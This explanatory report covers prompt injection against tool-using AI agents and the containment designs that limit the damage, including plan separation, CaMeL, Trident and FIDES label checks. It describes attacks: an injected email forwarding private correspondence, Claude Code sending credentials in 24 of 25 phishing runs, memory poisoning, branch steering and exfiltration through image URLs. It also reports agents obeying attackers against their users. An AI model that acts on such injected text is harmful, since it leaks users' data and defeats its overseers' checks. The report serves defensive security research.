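# Containment controls for tool-using AI agents, and the evidence that they reduce incidents

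## How injected text can take over an agent's tools

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, letting it request actions and read the results. Through its tools, an agent can search a mailbox, edit files, run commands or send messages, usually with the permissions of the person it works for. It also reads a lot of text written by strangers, such as emails, web pages and code comments. Attackers exploit this with prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow their instructions. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022, according to VentureBeat. Developers train models to ignore injected text and build filters to catch it. Containment controls are designed on the assumption that some will still get through, and they limit what a hijacked agent can reach, change or send out.

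### The agent loop

An employee might ask an agent to summarise the emails about Project X and send the summary to a manager. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of six steps, including two optional ones (fetching material from a database, and reasoning in writing before acting). For this task, the loop runs roughly as follows.

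1. The software assembles the model's input: a system message, in which the developer sets out the agent's job and rules; a description of each tool, here one for searching mail, one for reading it and one for sending it; and the employee's request.
2. The model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The first call might be a mail search for "Project X".
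3. Software outside the model runs the search. The model itself touches nothing.
4. The software appends the search results to the context, the running text that the model reads afresh on every turn.
5. The model reads the longer context and produces its next call, and so on until the summary has gone out.

Suppose one of the emails came from outside the company and contains a line asking any assistant that reads it to forward the Project X correspondence to an outside address. After step 4, that line is in the same context as the employee's request. If the model treats it as part of the task, its next call is an ordinary request to send mail. The mail server will accept the request because it comes from an authorised account, so the attack works without a leaked password or a software crash. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites a similar case, the EchoLeak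 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which allowed an injection to extract data without any action by the user.

Older software has a good defense against a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a name. Programmers prevent this with prepared statements, which fix the command's structure first and pass the user's text separately, so the database never interprets that text as a command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, points out that language models have no equivalent. They receive instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the system message more weight than a web page. But the models only learn a tendency to treat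 the marked parts differently, and a clever enough text can overcome it.

A model trained to ignore every instruction it finds in a document couldn't do some of the tasks people give agents. For example, a user may ask an agent to follow the set-up steps in a project's configuration file, or to choose between two actions depending on whether a page contains a certain notice. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks.

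Injection is direct when the attacker's text arrives in the user's prompt, and indirect when it arrives in content that the agent reads while working, as in the Project X email. Tool descriptions are also text in the agent's context, so an attacker who writes one can hide instructions in it, which is called tool poisoning. In OpenAI's tests, its GPT-5.6 Sol model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

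Direct injection is much harder to resist when an honest user has been tricked into entering the malicious prompt. Anthropic's May 2026 engineering account, *How we contain Claude across products*, describes an internal exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and post them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model had no anomaly to detect because the instructions came from the user.

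### What an attacker needs in order to steal data

An attacker can steal data through injection only if the agent can read private data, takes in untrusted content, and can send data out. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows how the danger grows as these combine. Injection alone lets an attacker plant false information in a chat. If the agent can also send data out, the attacker can collect the chat history. If the agent also has tools that fetch the user's private data, the attacker can collect that too.

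The Project X agent meets all three conditions, and it could hardly do its job without them. Removing any one would prevent the theft but not every other harm. For example, an agent that cannot send anything can still delete a folder or write a false summary. The ways data can leave are also easy to overlook. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists several that don't involve a send button, including images whose web address carries the stolen text and any command that looks up a domain name.

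### Containment and the principles behind it

Training can make a model less likely to follow injected text. Detection uses a second model or a filter to flag suspicious inputs or actions. Both methods are probabilistic, so neither guarantees that an attack will fail. Users can also be asked to approve each step, but Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew.

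A containment control uses software outside the model to limit what the agent can do, even if an attacker has hijacked it. If the Project X agent's mail tool can send only to the manager, the injected line may still cause the model to request the forward, but the tool will reject the request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains this idea in terms of operating systems, which treat every program as potentially hostile. Containment relies mostly on three old principles.

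Least privilege means that a component gets only the permissions its task requires. Android, for instance, stops one app from reading another app's files. The principle is harder to apply to agents because an agent, unlike an app, gets a new purpose with every request. An employee may ask for a summary of Project X today and help with expenses tomorrow, and those tasks require different permissions.

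A reference monitor is trusted software that checks each requested action against a policy and permits or rejects it before it runs. The monitor must withstand attack, since a hijacked model can send it any input.

Complete mediation means that the monitor checks every action. A monitor that inspects outgoing mail but ignores the calendar tool, which can also email invitations to strangers, leaves a gap that attackers will look for.

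Even a flawless monitor enforces only the policy someone wrote. A rule that the agent may write only to company addresses would block the email to the outsider in the Project X case, but it wouldn't stop an injected instruction from sending the correspondence to the wrong colleague.

### Would a robust enough model make containment unnecessary?

Containment takes away functions that users want, which is harder to justify if training is on its way to curing the underlying defect. This objection has become much stronger since 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that, on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 100 attempts got through to Claude Opus 4.5 in 63% of cases. By May 2026, Anthropic was reporting success rates on a Gray Swan benchmark of about 0.1% against Claude Opus 4.7 for a single attempt and 5 to 6% after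 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to what has failed. Opus 5 followed in July, and Anthropic's Boris Cherny called it "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives even lower figures: 0.1% on one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within fifteen. These come from a different Gray Swan benchmark than the Opus 4.7 figures, so the two sets don't form a single trend.

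An attack with a 0.1% success rate is likely to succeed at least once if it is tried enough times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, that is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. An attacker can make that many attempts by sending the same email to a thousand inboxes, as Anthropic notes in its system card.

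Real attempts aren't independent, though. The table uses published figures to compare the observed success rate after repeated attempts with the rate that single-attempt success would imply if attempts were independent.

| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Observed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
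| Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% | Anthropic |

Rounding may explain the gap in the last two rows. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 5 of 7,124 runs, which is closer to 0.07% than 0.1%, and at that rate independence predicts the 1.0% that Gray Swan observed. The gap for the older models is real. Attacks succeed repeatedly against some set-ups and never against others, so a failed attempt is evidence that the next will fail too. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time against one set-up in a hundred and never against the rest. The average success rate is still 0.1%, but a thousand attempts on a randomly chosen set-up would produce at least one success only about 1% of the time, compared with 63% if attempts were independent. An attacker who learns from each failure has the opposite effect, because later attempts become more likely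 to succeed.

The average number of thefts is the same whether or not the injection attempts are independent. If an attacker sends an email to a thousand inboxes and each copy has a 0.1% chance of working, the average is one theft. But if the copies either all work or all fail, there is a 0.1% chance that the attacker robs all thousand inboxes at once.

The benchmark figures may also make the models look safer than they are. The September benchmark replays 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its public competitions, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. The system card leaves out models that the competitors had targeted, because attackers tailor their attacks to a model and those models score worse. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but a determined attacker will also tailor attacks to the target model. Scores also depend heavily on the attack set. Opus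 5 scored 2.0% within fifteen attempts in The Decoder's report and 4.8% in the September card, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and Anthropic had changed some of the test conditions. No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, but if they were a random sample of real ones, up to about 2.3% of such scenarios could still be breakable.

Most organisations do not run the most robust model in its best setting. In the September comparison, attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts 9.2% of the time against the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. The rate for Fable 5.1 was 4.1% when it operated a graphical interface, compared with 0.3% in coding. Cross reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks in October, so nearly three in a hundred succeeded. Robustness can also fall from one version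 to the next. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking injections than earlier versions.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. This is unproven, and the fall in attack rates since 2025 makes it slightly less plausible. The case for containment doesn't depend on it, because a robust model makes hijacking rarer but doesn't limit what a hijacked agent can reach. In the case of the phished employee, robustness to hidden text was irrelevant. Anthropic also concludes that protection in the model "can't stand alone".

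### Reports, attempts, successes and incidents

Arguments about whether these controls work often conflate different kinds of events. A vulnerability report describes an exploitable weakness. Anthropic received several about Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026, including three about code that ran before the user agreed to trust a folder. The number of such reports depends heavily on how many people are looking for weaknesses.

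An attack attempt occurs when somebody puts hostile text where an agent may read it. The attack succeeds if it achieves the attacker's goal, in a test or in real use. The 24 runs in which the agent sent off credentials were successful attacks, but they happened in a controlled exercise.

An incident is a harmful event in real use in which private data reaches someone not entitled to it, or an agent makes a damaging change that nobody with authority wanted. If the Project X agent requests the forward and the mail tool blocks it, the injection has worked on the model but no incident has occurred. Anyone testing containment therefore needs to specify whether they count the model's request or the completed action. The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of real use, for example per deployment per year.

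Incidents are also the hardest of these events to count. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attackers tried both to carry out the attack and to conceal it from the user. Anthropic notes that when a poisoned tool result causes an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

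## Planning before the agent reads untrusted content

The hidden line in the Project X email is dangerous because the model that reads it also chooses the next tool call. Plane separation gives those two jobs to different parts of the system. The control plane decides which tools to call based on the user's request. The data plane holds the emails and web pages that the tools return. In the strictest version, the agent chooses every tool call before it opens the first email. Looser versions let untrusted text influence later calls, but only in limited ways.

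Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways of building tool-using agents. In all six, untrusted text must have no way to trigger a harmful action once a model has taken it in. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern rules out some tasks to make others safe. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, recommends assuming that anyone who gets text into a model's input controls everything the model then produces, including its tool calls.

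### Six design patterns

The action-selector is the most restrictive design. The model translates the user's request into one of a few predefined actions, and the results never return to the model. A customer service chatbot might choose between showing a link to the last order and opening the password settings. Since only the user's request enters the model, a poisoned web page can't affect it. Malicious text that the user pastes into the request could still make it pick the wrong action. The agent can't summarise or compare anything, because that would require reading results.

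In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent lists its tool calls before it reads any results. To send today's schedule to John Doe, the agent plans one call that reads the calendar and one that emails Doe. A model then reads the calendar, including any text an attacker has put there, and writes the body of the email. Injected text can change the body but can't add a third call. The pattern doesn't work for tasks in which one result determines which tool to use next.

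A plan also gives little protection if its steps are too broad. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an agent limited to finding and moving files could still find sensitive ones and move them to a public network drive. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends giving the agent only the tool its current step needs, so that it can't send mail while using a calculator.

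Map-reduce gives each untrusted document to a separate model that can't take harmful actions. If the task is to email this month's invoices to the accounts department, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A second stage then emails the files marked "yes". A malicious file can trick its model into marking it as an invoice, but it can't affect the answer for any other file. Map-reduce doesn't suit tasks that require reading documents together, such as finding contradictions between two contracts.

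Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and holds the tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, has no tools, and returns its output under a label such as VAR1. The privileged model can pass VAR1 to a tool without seeing the text, and ordinary software substitutes the real text when the call runs. An attacker can still corrupt anything the quarantined model writes, such as a summary or an extracted address. The privileged model also can't do tasks that require it to read the text before choosing its next step.

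Some versions let the privileged model read the quarantined model's output if it is limited to a narrow format, such as yes or no, but it's hard to say how narrow the format must be. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest passing on descriptions of outside code with method names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubts this is safe, because an attacker could fit a dangerous suggestion into a method name.

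In code-then-execute, the privileged model writes a whole program before any untrusted text arrives. The program can call tools, repeat steps and pass text to quarantined models. Google DeepMind's CaMeL works this way, and also tracks where each value came from so that software can check calls against a policy. Injected text can still change the values the program handles, including the body of an email. A program can do more than a fixed list of calls, but the model must write code in advance for every case the program will meet. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) applies the idea to a web-browsing agent, Baya, and limits it to tasks whose workflow the agent can determine in advance.

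Context minimisation deals with malicious text in the user's own prompt. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to get a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the software then deletes the request from the context. The model writes its reply from the query results alone, so the added text can't shape the reply directly. It can still affect the query, and the database may contain an injection. The agent also loses any detail of the request that the query didn't capture.

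### Project X under two of the patterns

With plan-then-execute, the Project X agent plans its tool calls from the employee's request: search the mail for "Project X", read the matching emails, and send a summary to the manager. When the agent then reads the injected line in the outsider's email, the software won't forward the correspondence because the plan has no step for that.

But the model that writes the summary has read the outsider's email. If the attacker had instead written that the client had cancelled the project, the manager might receive that claim in a message from a trusted colleague.

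The dual LLM version works as follows.

1. The privileged model calls the mail search and receives the label EMAILS.
2. It asks the quarantined model to summarise EMAILS, and receives the label SUMMARY.
3. It calls the mail tool with the manager's address and SUMMARY as the body.

The privileged model never reads the injected line, but the quarantined model does, so the summary may still be false. Beurer-Kellner et al. warn that a tampered draft could also hide sensitive data in non-printing characters or carry a new injection to a colleague.

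The recipient is safe in both versions only because the employee named the manager. If the employee had asked the agent to send the summary to whoever leads the project, the agent would have had to find the address in the emails, where an attacker could plant a false one. Bank details carry the same risk. In an example from *Trident* (2026), a caterer's invoice contains an injected line saying the bank details have changed. If a plan takes the account number from the email, the attacker gets the money through a payment the user requested.

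### Control flow and data flow

These attacks leave the agent's control flow intact and corrupt its data flow. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) define control-flow integrity as a guarantee that the planner alone determines which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means that untrusted data can't manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that determine which branch runs. Separating the two models provides only control-flow integrity.

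The difference matters more when a plan has many branches. Foerster and colleagues built an agent that operates a computer through its screen, following a plan written before it sees the screen. To allow for many situations, the plan includes questions for a quarantined model, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, with a branch for each answer. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of 97 tasks for agents with ordinary tools. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

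An attacker can exploit the plan's branches by disguising an advertisement as a cookie banner. The quarantined model identifies it as a banner, the agent follows the branch for closing it, and the click opens the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. It doesn't violate control-flow integrity, because every step was in the plan.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested 74 attack configurations of this kind in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. Attacks succeeded in 90.5% of the configurations against an ordinary agent and in 87.8% against the agent with a fixed branching plan, so isolating the planner gave almost no protection. The benchmark targets this weakness, so the figures don't measure how common the attack is.

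Zingrillo and colleagues' design, COBRA, attaches limits to each branch in advance, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may submit. It stopped every attack in their benchmark and kept 97% of performance on tasks without an attack. COBRA doesn't check whether the observation that selected a branch was true, so an attacker can still choose between two outcomes if the limits permit both.

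### When the data must decide the plan

Some requests name every action, such as "Send an email to Jane telling her I'll be 15 minutes late." These tasks are data-independent, because the agent can choose its tools before reading anything. In a data-dependent task, the agent's next action legitimately depends on what it reads.

The request "Do what is on my to-do list" is data-dependent, so the planner can't fix the tool calls before the list is read. The items on the list determine whether the task needs the calendar, mail or payments tool. The planner could plan to read the list and carry out each item, but then anyone able to add an item could choose a tool call. If only the user can edit the list, the planner can safely treat it as part of the request. The danger comes from shared lists and lists that an app fills from incoming email.

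*Trident* separates full dependence on untrusted content, as in "Do what Jane's email says", from partial dependence, in which the request also limits the subject, the sender or the account to use. Software can check the agent's actions against those limits, but with full dependence, no policy can always tell the user's intention from the attacker's.

Even a task that looks predictable can need a new plan. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, describe an agent that plans to fetch sales figures from a billing service and finds that the service has moved to a new address. With a fixed plan, the agent can only repeat the failed call. Debugging is even harder to plan, because each test failure determines which file to open next. A planner can add branches for the errors it expects, but it can't list every possible error.

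AgentDojo, the standard benchmark, contains few tasks that require the agent to change its plan or permissions. Xiang and colleagues cite a count of 6 out of 97, and *Trident* cites a broader count of 20 that are data-dependent. Fixed plans therefore score better on AgentDojo than they would in more varied work. Wang and colleagues found the same problem with earlier benchmarks when they tested eight defences on tasks that depend on context. Many of the defences had looked effective on those benchmarks because they suppressed the content that context-dependent tasks require, and none combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low latency.

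*Trident* introduces a benchmark, ReplanInject, in which 43 of 45 tasks leave part of the plan to untrusted content. Using GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 46.4% of AgentDojo runs under attack but only 9.8% on ReplanInject, and no attack succeeded. In nearly half of its ReplanInject runs, CaMeL's policy blocked a harmless call because it depended on untrusted data.

### Letting the plan change

Newer systems give the planner some information from untrusted text without letting it read the text. In *Trident*, the planner can query a quarantined model, but it receives an answer only if the possible answers form a finite set fixed in advance. For the caterer's email, it might query whether there is an invoice and which of three approved vendors sent it. The first answer carries one bit of information and the second log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The planner does not receive the invoice amount or the text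 of any reply.

A third model writes the permissions for the task before any model reads the email. These permissions allow one payment, up to a cap, to an account in the company's vendor records. A payment to the changed bank details in the email therefore fails the check. An attacker could still inflate the amount up to the cap, or redirect the payment to another approved vendor.

The software counts the bits that reach the planner. If an administrator allows β bits of answers and σ bits of feedback about whether actions succeeded, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of visible actions, as long as the other inputs stay the same. If both limits are zero, the attacker can't change the sequence. The researchers proved this and checked the proof by computer.

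The bound is loose at realistic settings. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits of answers and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model, and 24 bits allow nearly 17 million sequences. The budgets never took effect in the main experiments, so the good results came from the sealed text, the permissions and the user's review.

The table gives the ReplanInject results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Progent has a model write the agent's permissions and update them as tool results arrive. FIDES hides untrusted values from the planner, and the version in the table asks the user to approve calls that its policy would otherwise block.

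| Defence | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed if the user approves everything | Attacks that succeed if the user rejects every request showing the attacker's call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 12.9% | No requests |
| CaMeL | 8.8% | 0% | No requests |
| Progent | 55.7% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| FIDES with approvals | 75.2% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Trident | 64.4% | 3.4% | 0% |

FIDES completed more tasks than Trident here, although Trident completed more with GPT-4.1. FIDES's lead came partly from letting its planner read text derived from untrusted data in 90% of runs, after which the user's review was the only check. Trident keeps that text from its planner, and even a tool call that the user approves must stay within the administrator's rules.

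Trident still asked for approval about once per attacked run on ReplanInject, and with GPT-4.1 it cost 3.8 times as much as Progent. It completed only 22% to 41% of attacked runs on the partially dependent tasks in which the content decided which actions to take. When the user simply asked the agent to do what an email said and approved everything, 14% to 28% of attacks succeeded. Trident also can't prevent a misleading summary.

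*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar restriction to systems in which a central planner assigns work to several agents. An agent that fails a task picks the reason from a fixed list, and the planner repairs the plan using a fixed set of operations. A malicious agent can lie about why it failed, but it can't send the planner instructions. With two GPT-5.6 models, Kaer blocked 92.3% and 88.0% of attacks, compared with 69.8% and 80.4% for ControlValve, an earlier defence that restricts agents to a predefined control flow.

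Kaer fails some tasks because the fixed list doesn't let an agent explain an unusual failure in its own words. Kaer replans only when an agent reports a failure, so a malicious agent can return false results and report success. Adding a model to check the agents' output raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 96.8%, but that model has to read the untrusted output.

### Relative security

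A leak is hard to define for an agent whose job includes disclosing information. Noninterference, a classic standard in computer security, requires that nothing an attacker observes depends on the user's private data. An assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times fails this standard even when it works as intended.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if an attacker who can tell private values apart through injection could also tell them apart by sending some input to the reference agent.

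Two runs leak a pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if the user's data is σ₁ in one and σ₂ in the other, and the attacker does the same thing in both but observes different results. Relative security requires that for every pair the agent leaks, two runs of the reference leak the same pair, though the attacker may send the reference a different message. An injection that obtains the user's calendar from the meeting assistant therefore passes, because an honest meeting request would have obtained it too, but an injection that also obtains a password reset code fails.

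Dongol proved verdicts for 25 small example agents and checked the proofs by computer. One agent uses the dual LLM design without data tags. Its plan is to read the user's private notes and an attacker's email, have the quarantined model draft a reply from both, and send the reply to the attacker. Without an injection, the draft would depend only on the email, but an injection can make the quarantined model quote the notes. The agent then leaks the notes through a call that was already in its plan.

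Software can stop this by tagging a draft as private if any of its inputs was private, so that the monitor can refuse to send it. Dongol proved that this version is secure however the quarantined model behaves, as long as the attacker can't see the refused requests. But the monitor also refuses to send the legitimate reply, because it was drafted from the same private input.

A branch in the plan can leak information even when the data carry tags. For example, a plan might send the attacker 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public constants in the plan, so they pass the tag check. An injection can tell the model to answer so that the plan sends 1 if the private notes have a certain value and 0 otherwise. The attacker learns one bit, and could learn more if the agent ran the plan again for another email.

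CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags values according to the conditions that led to them. Dongol leaves a proof of that mode to future work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports a criticism that CaMeL's interpreter misses some of these dependencies, particularly those from a branch the program didn't take.

Dongol's most general positive result is about a fence, a rule that withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. If the fence permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the time at which the model obeys it doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses. The proof covers the content and order of the attacker's messages, but not their exact timing.

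A fence around the mail tool would stop the Project X agent from sending its summary. A separate send tool for each recipient, as one of Dongol's examples suggests, could solve this. The fence could then leave only the tool that sends to the manager available. The theorem would cover injected calls to every other tool, but not an injected message to the manager.

Relative security can also permit an injection that leaks far more than the honest task does. Suppose that in the honest task an attacker guesses a secret and is told whether the guess was right. An injection that reveals the whole secret would still meet the standard, because for any two secrets, some guess in the honest task would have distinguished them. Dongol defines a stricter version that rejects this case, and the fence meets that version too. Both versions cover only leaks, so neither rules out an injection that deletes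 a folder or pays the wrong account.

### Which guarantees survive

If ordinary software runs a fixed plan and a monitor checks every call, text that arrives later can't add a tool call, even if an attacker completely controls the quarantined model. That text can still make a summary false or an account number wrong, and it can influence which branch of the plan runs. A fixed plan also doesn't help if the original request is malicious. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, for example, a planner could have written the theft into the plan.

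The guarantee also fails if developers wrongly treat a source as trusted. For example, a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders contains text that outsiders wrote. Stored memory is easier to overlook. Dongol models SpAIware, an attack in which a web page made ChatGPT save an instruction to its long-term memory. When later conversations loaded the instruction, ChatGPT followed it and sent the user's messages to the attacker through image URLs. A fence that returns the tools at the start of each conversation doesn't stop this attack if it treats the memory as safe. Dongol proved that the protection is restored if loading the memory counts as reading untrusted text.

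## Tracking where data came from and checking each tool call

A fixed plan stops an attacker from adding a tool call. But checking only the plan doesn't catch an account number that came from a stranger's email instead of the user, or a message containing data its recipient isn't allowed to read. In information-flow control, software labels each piece of data with its source and permitted readers, updates the labels as the agent combines data, and checks them before each tool call runs. The idea dates from the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) adapted it for AI agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, which describes a Microsoft system called FIDES.

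### Labels and the join rule

A FIDES label has two parts. The integrity part is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), depending on whether an attacker could have written the data. The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data, which for an email is the sender and the recipients.

When the agent derives something from two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label. It is untrusted if either input was untrusted, and only people who may read both inputs may read it. Costa and colleagues write this operation, the join, as ⊔. For example:

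(T, {A, B, C}) ⊔ (U, {B, C, D}) = (U, {B, C})

The labels form a lattice, meaning here that any two labels have a single least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Software can therefore combine any number of labels, and the order doesn't affect the result.

The join is easy to apply when a program adds two numbers, but it is much cruder for a language model because software can't detect which parts of the input the model used. FIDES therefore labels the model's output with the join of the labels on its entire input.

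### How FIDES hides data from the planner

If an ordinary agent reads one untrusted email, its whole context becomes untrusted, and so does every later decision. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable, as in the dual LLM pattern. FIDES hides only data that would make the context's label stricter, so the planner can still see a trusted date next to an untrusted message.

1. The planner reads the context and requests a tool call. The call takes the context's label.
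2. Software replaces any variable names in the arguments with the stored values, which keep their own labels.
3. A policy engine checks the labels on the call and its arguments, and blocks the call if they violate the tool's policy.
4. If the call passes, the tool runs and software labels each field of the result.
5. Software adds a field to the context if its label is no stricter than the context's. Otherwise it stores the field and shows the planner only a variable name.

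When the planner needs information about a variable's contents, it can inspect the variable, which copies the value into the context and makes the context's label stricter for the rest of the task. It can instead query a quarantined model about the value. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label is the join of the labels on everything in the quarantined model's input.

The planner can also restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that must check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The planner inspects only the yes or no, so the emails contribute one bit to the decision and a policy can allow the calendar call. Costa and colleagues did not include this format in their benchmark tests.

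### The two policies

In FIDES, each tool call carries a label for the decision to make the call and a label for each argument. FIDES checks these labels against two policies, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls trusted action and permitted flow.

- **Trusted action:** the decision to make the call has integrity T, and so does every argument that the tool's policy requires to be trusted.
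- **Permitted flow:** if the call sends data *d* to a set of recipients *R*, then *R* ⊆ readers(*d*). In other words, every recipient may already read the data.

FIDES requires a trusted action for tools that delete files or make payments. For most tools that send data, it accepts a call if the action is trusted or if every recipient is already entitled to read the data. A user can therefore share a private document with someone new, because the decision came from the user. A hijacked agent can still send messages, but only to people who could already read their contents. Requiring both policies would be safer, but it would stop users from sharing anything with a new reader.

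### The labels in the Project X task

Suppose the Project X search finds two emails. One is from a colleague to the employee and the manager. The other is from the outsider to the employee alone and contains the injected line. The manager's address comes from a trusted company directory.

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Colleague's email | Trusted | Colleague, employee, manager |
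| Outsider's email | Untrusted | Outsider, employee |
| Summary of both emails | Untrusted | Employee |

FIDES stores both emails in variables, and a quarantined model writes the summary. The planner then issues a call to send the summary to the manager. This call fails the permitted-flow policy because the manager was not a recipient of the outsider's email. But it passes the trusted-action policy because the planner selected both the call and the recipient without reading either email, so the summary goes out.

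The planner never sees the injected line, so the line can't prompt it to write to the outsider. If the planner did inspect the outsider's email, follow the injected line and try to forward the colleague's email, FIDES would block the call. The call would fail the trusted-action policy because the context is now untrusted, and the permitted-flow policy because the outsider isn't allowed to read the colleague's email. After that inspection, FIDES would also block the summary to the manager, so an unnecessary inspection can prevent the planner from completing the legitimate task.

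FIDES would still allow a false summary to be sent. It labels the summary's text untrusted, but the policy doesn't require the body of a message to be trusted. If it did, FIDES would also block every accurate summary of the outsider's email. Software could at least use the label to warn readers that the text came from an untrusted source.

The labels also don't track what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of calls. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of calls, changing the private data doesn't change what an outsider sees. But if an agent books a room only when a private email mentions redundancies, anyone who sees the booking can learn something about the email. Costa and colleagues accepted this gap because closing it would essentially mean banning every publicly visible call after the agent has read something private.

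### FIDES on AgentDojo

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack account. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. Each test pairs a user task with an attacker goal from the same environment and hides an injection in the data the agent will read. Code then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Costa and colleagues used an attack called Tool Knowledge, in which the injected text names the tools the agent should call.

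The table gives the number of successful attacks and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The completion rates are simple averages over the four environments.

| Agent | Successful attacks, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, checks off | 152 | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Ordinary, checks on | 0 | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, checks off | 21 | 60.6% | 77.6% |
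| FIDES, checks on | 0 | 50.0% | 60.8% |

The policy checks stopped every attack, even for an ordinary agent with no hidden variables. The variables let the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked, which raised the task completion rate by about 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, a reasoning model that used the variables more competently. With the checks off, hiding data lowered the completion rate by 24 points with GPT-4o and 6 with o1. Replacing an unprotected agent with FIDES and turning the checks on would have lowered it by about 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1.

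FIDES caused many of the failures by design. About 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks are data-dependent, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks. For example, a banking task might ask the agent to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it. FIDES blocks the payment once the planner has inspected the file.

Some of the successes were luck. In one task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The planner had access to the amounts but not the descriptions. It treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password, and AgentDojo counted the task as complete.

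The zeros in the attack column depend on a manual review. With the checks on, AgentDojo's own checker recorded three successful attacks against FIDES and 20 against the ordinary agent. Costa and colleagues discounted all 23. Some were calls that the policy had blocked but the checker still counted. Others were actions that the policy allowed, such as creating a calendar event with no participants. The rest only changed the agent's text, such as by making it recommend a particular place to visit. Discounting text changes is reasonable in a test of hijacked actions, but a recommendation planted by an attacker could still mislead a user.

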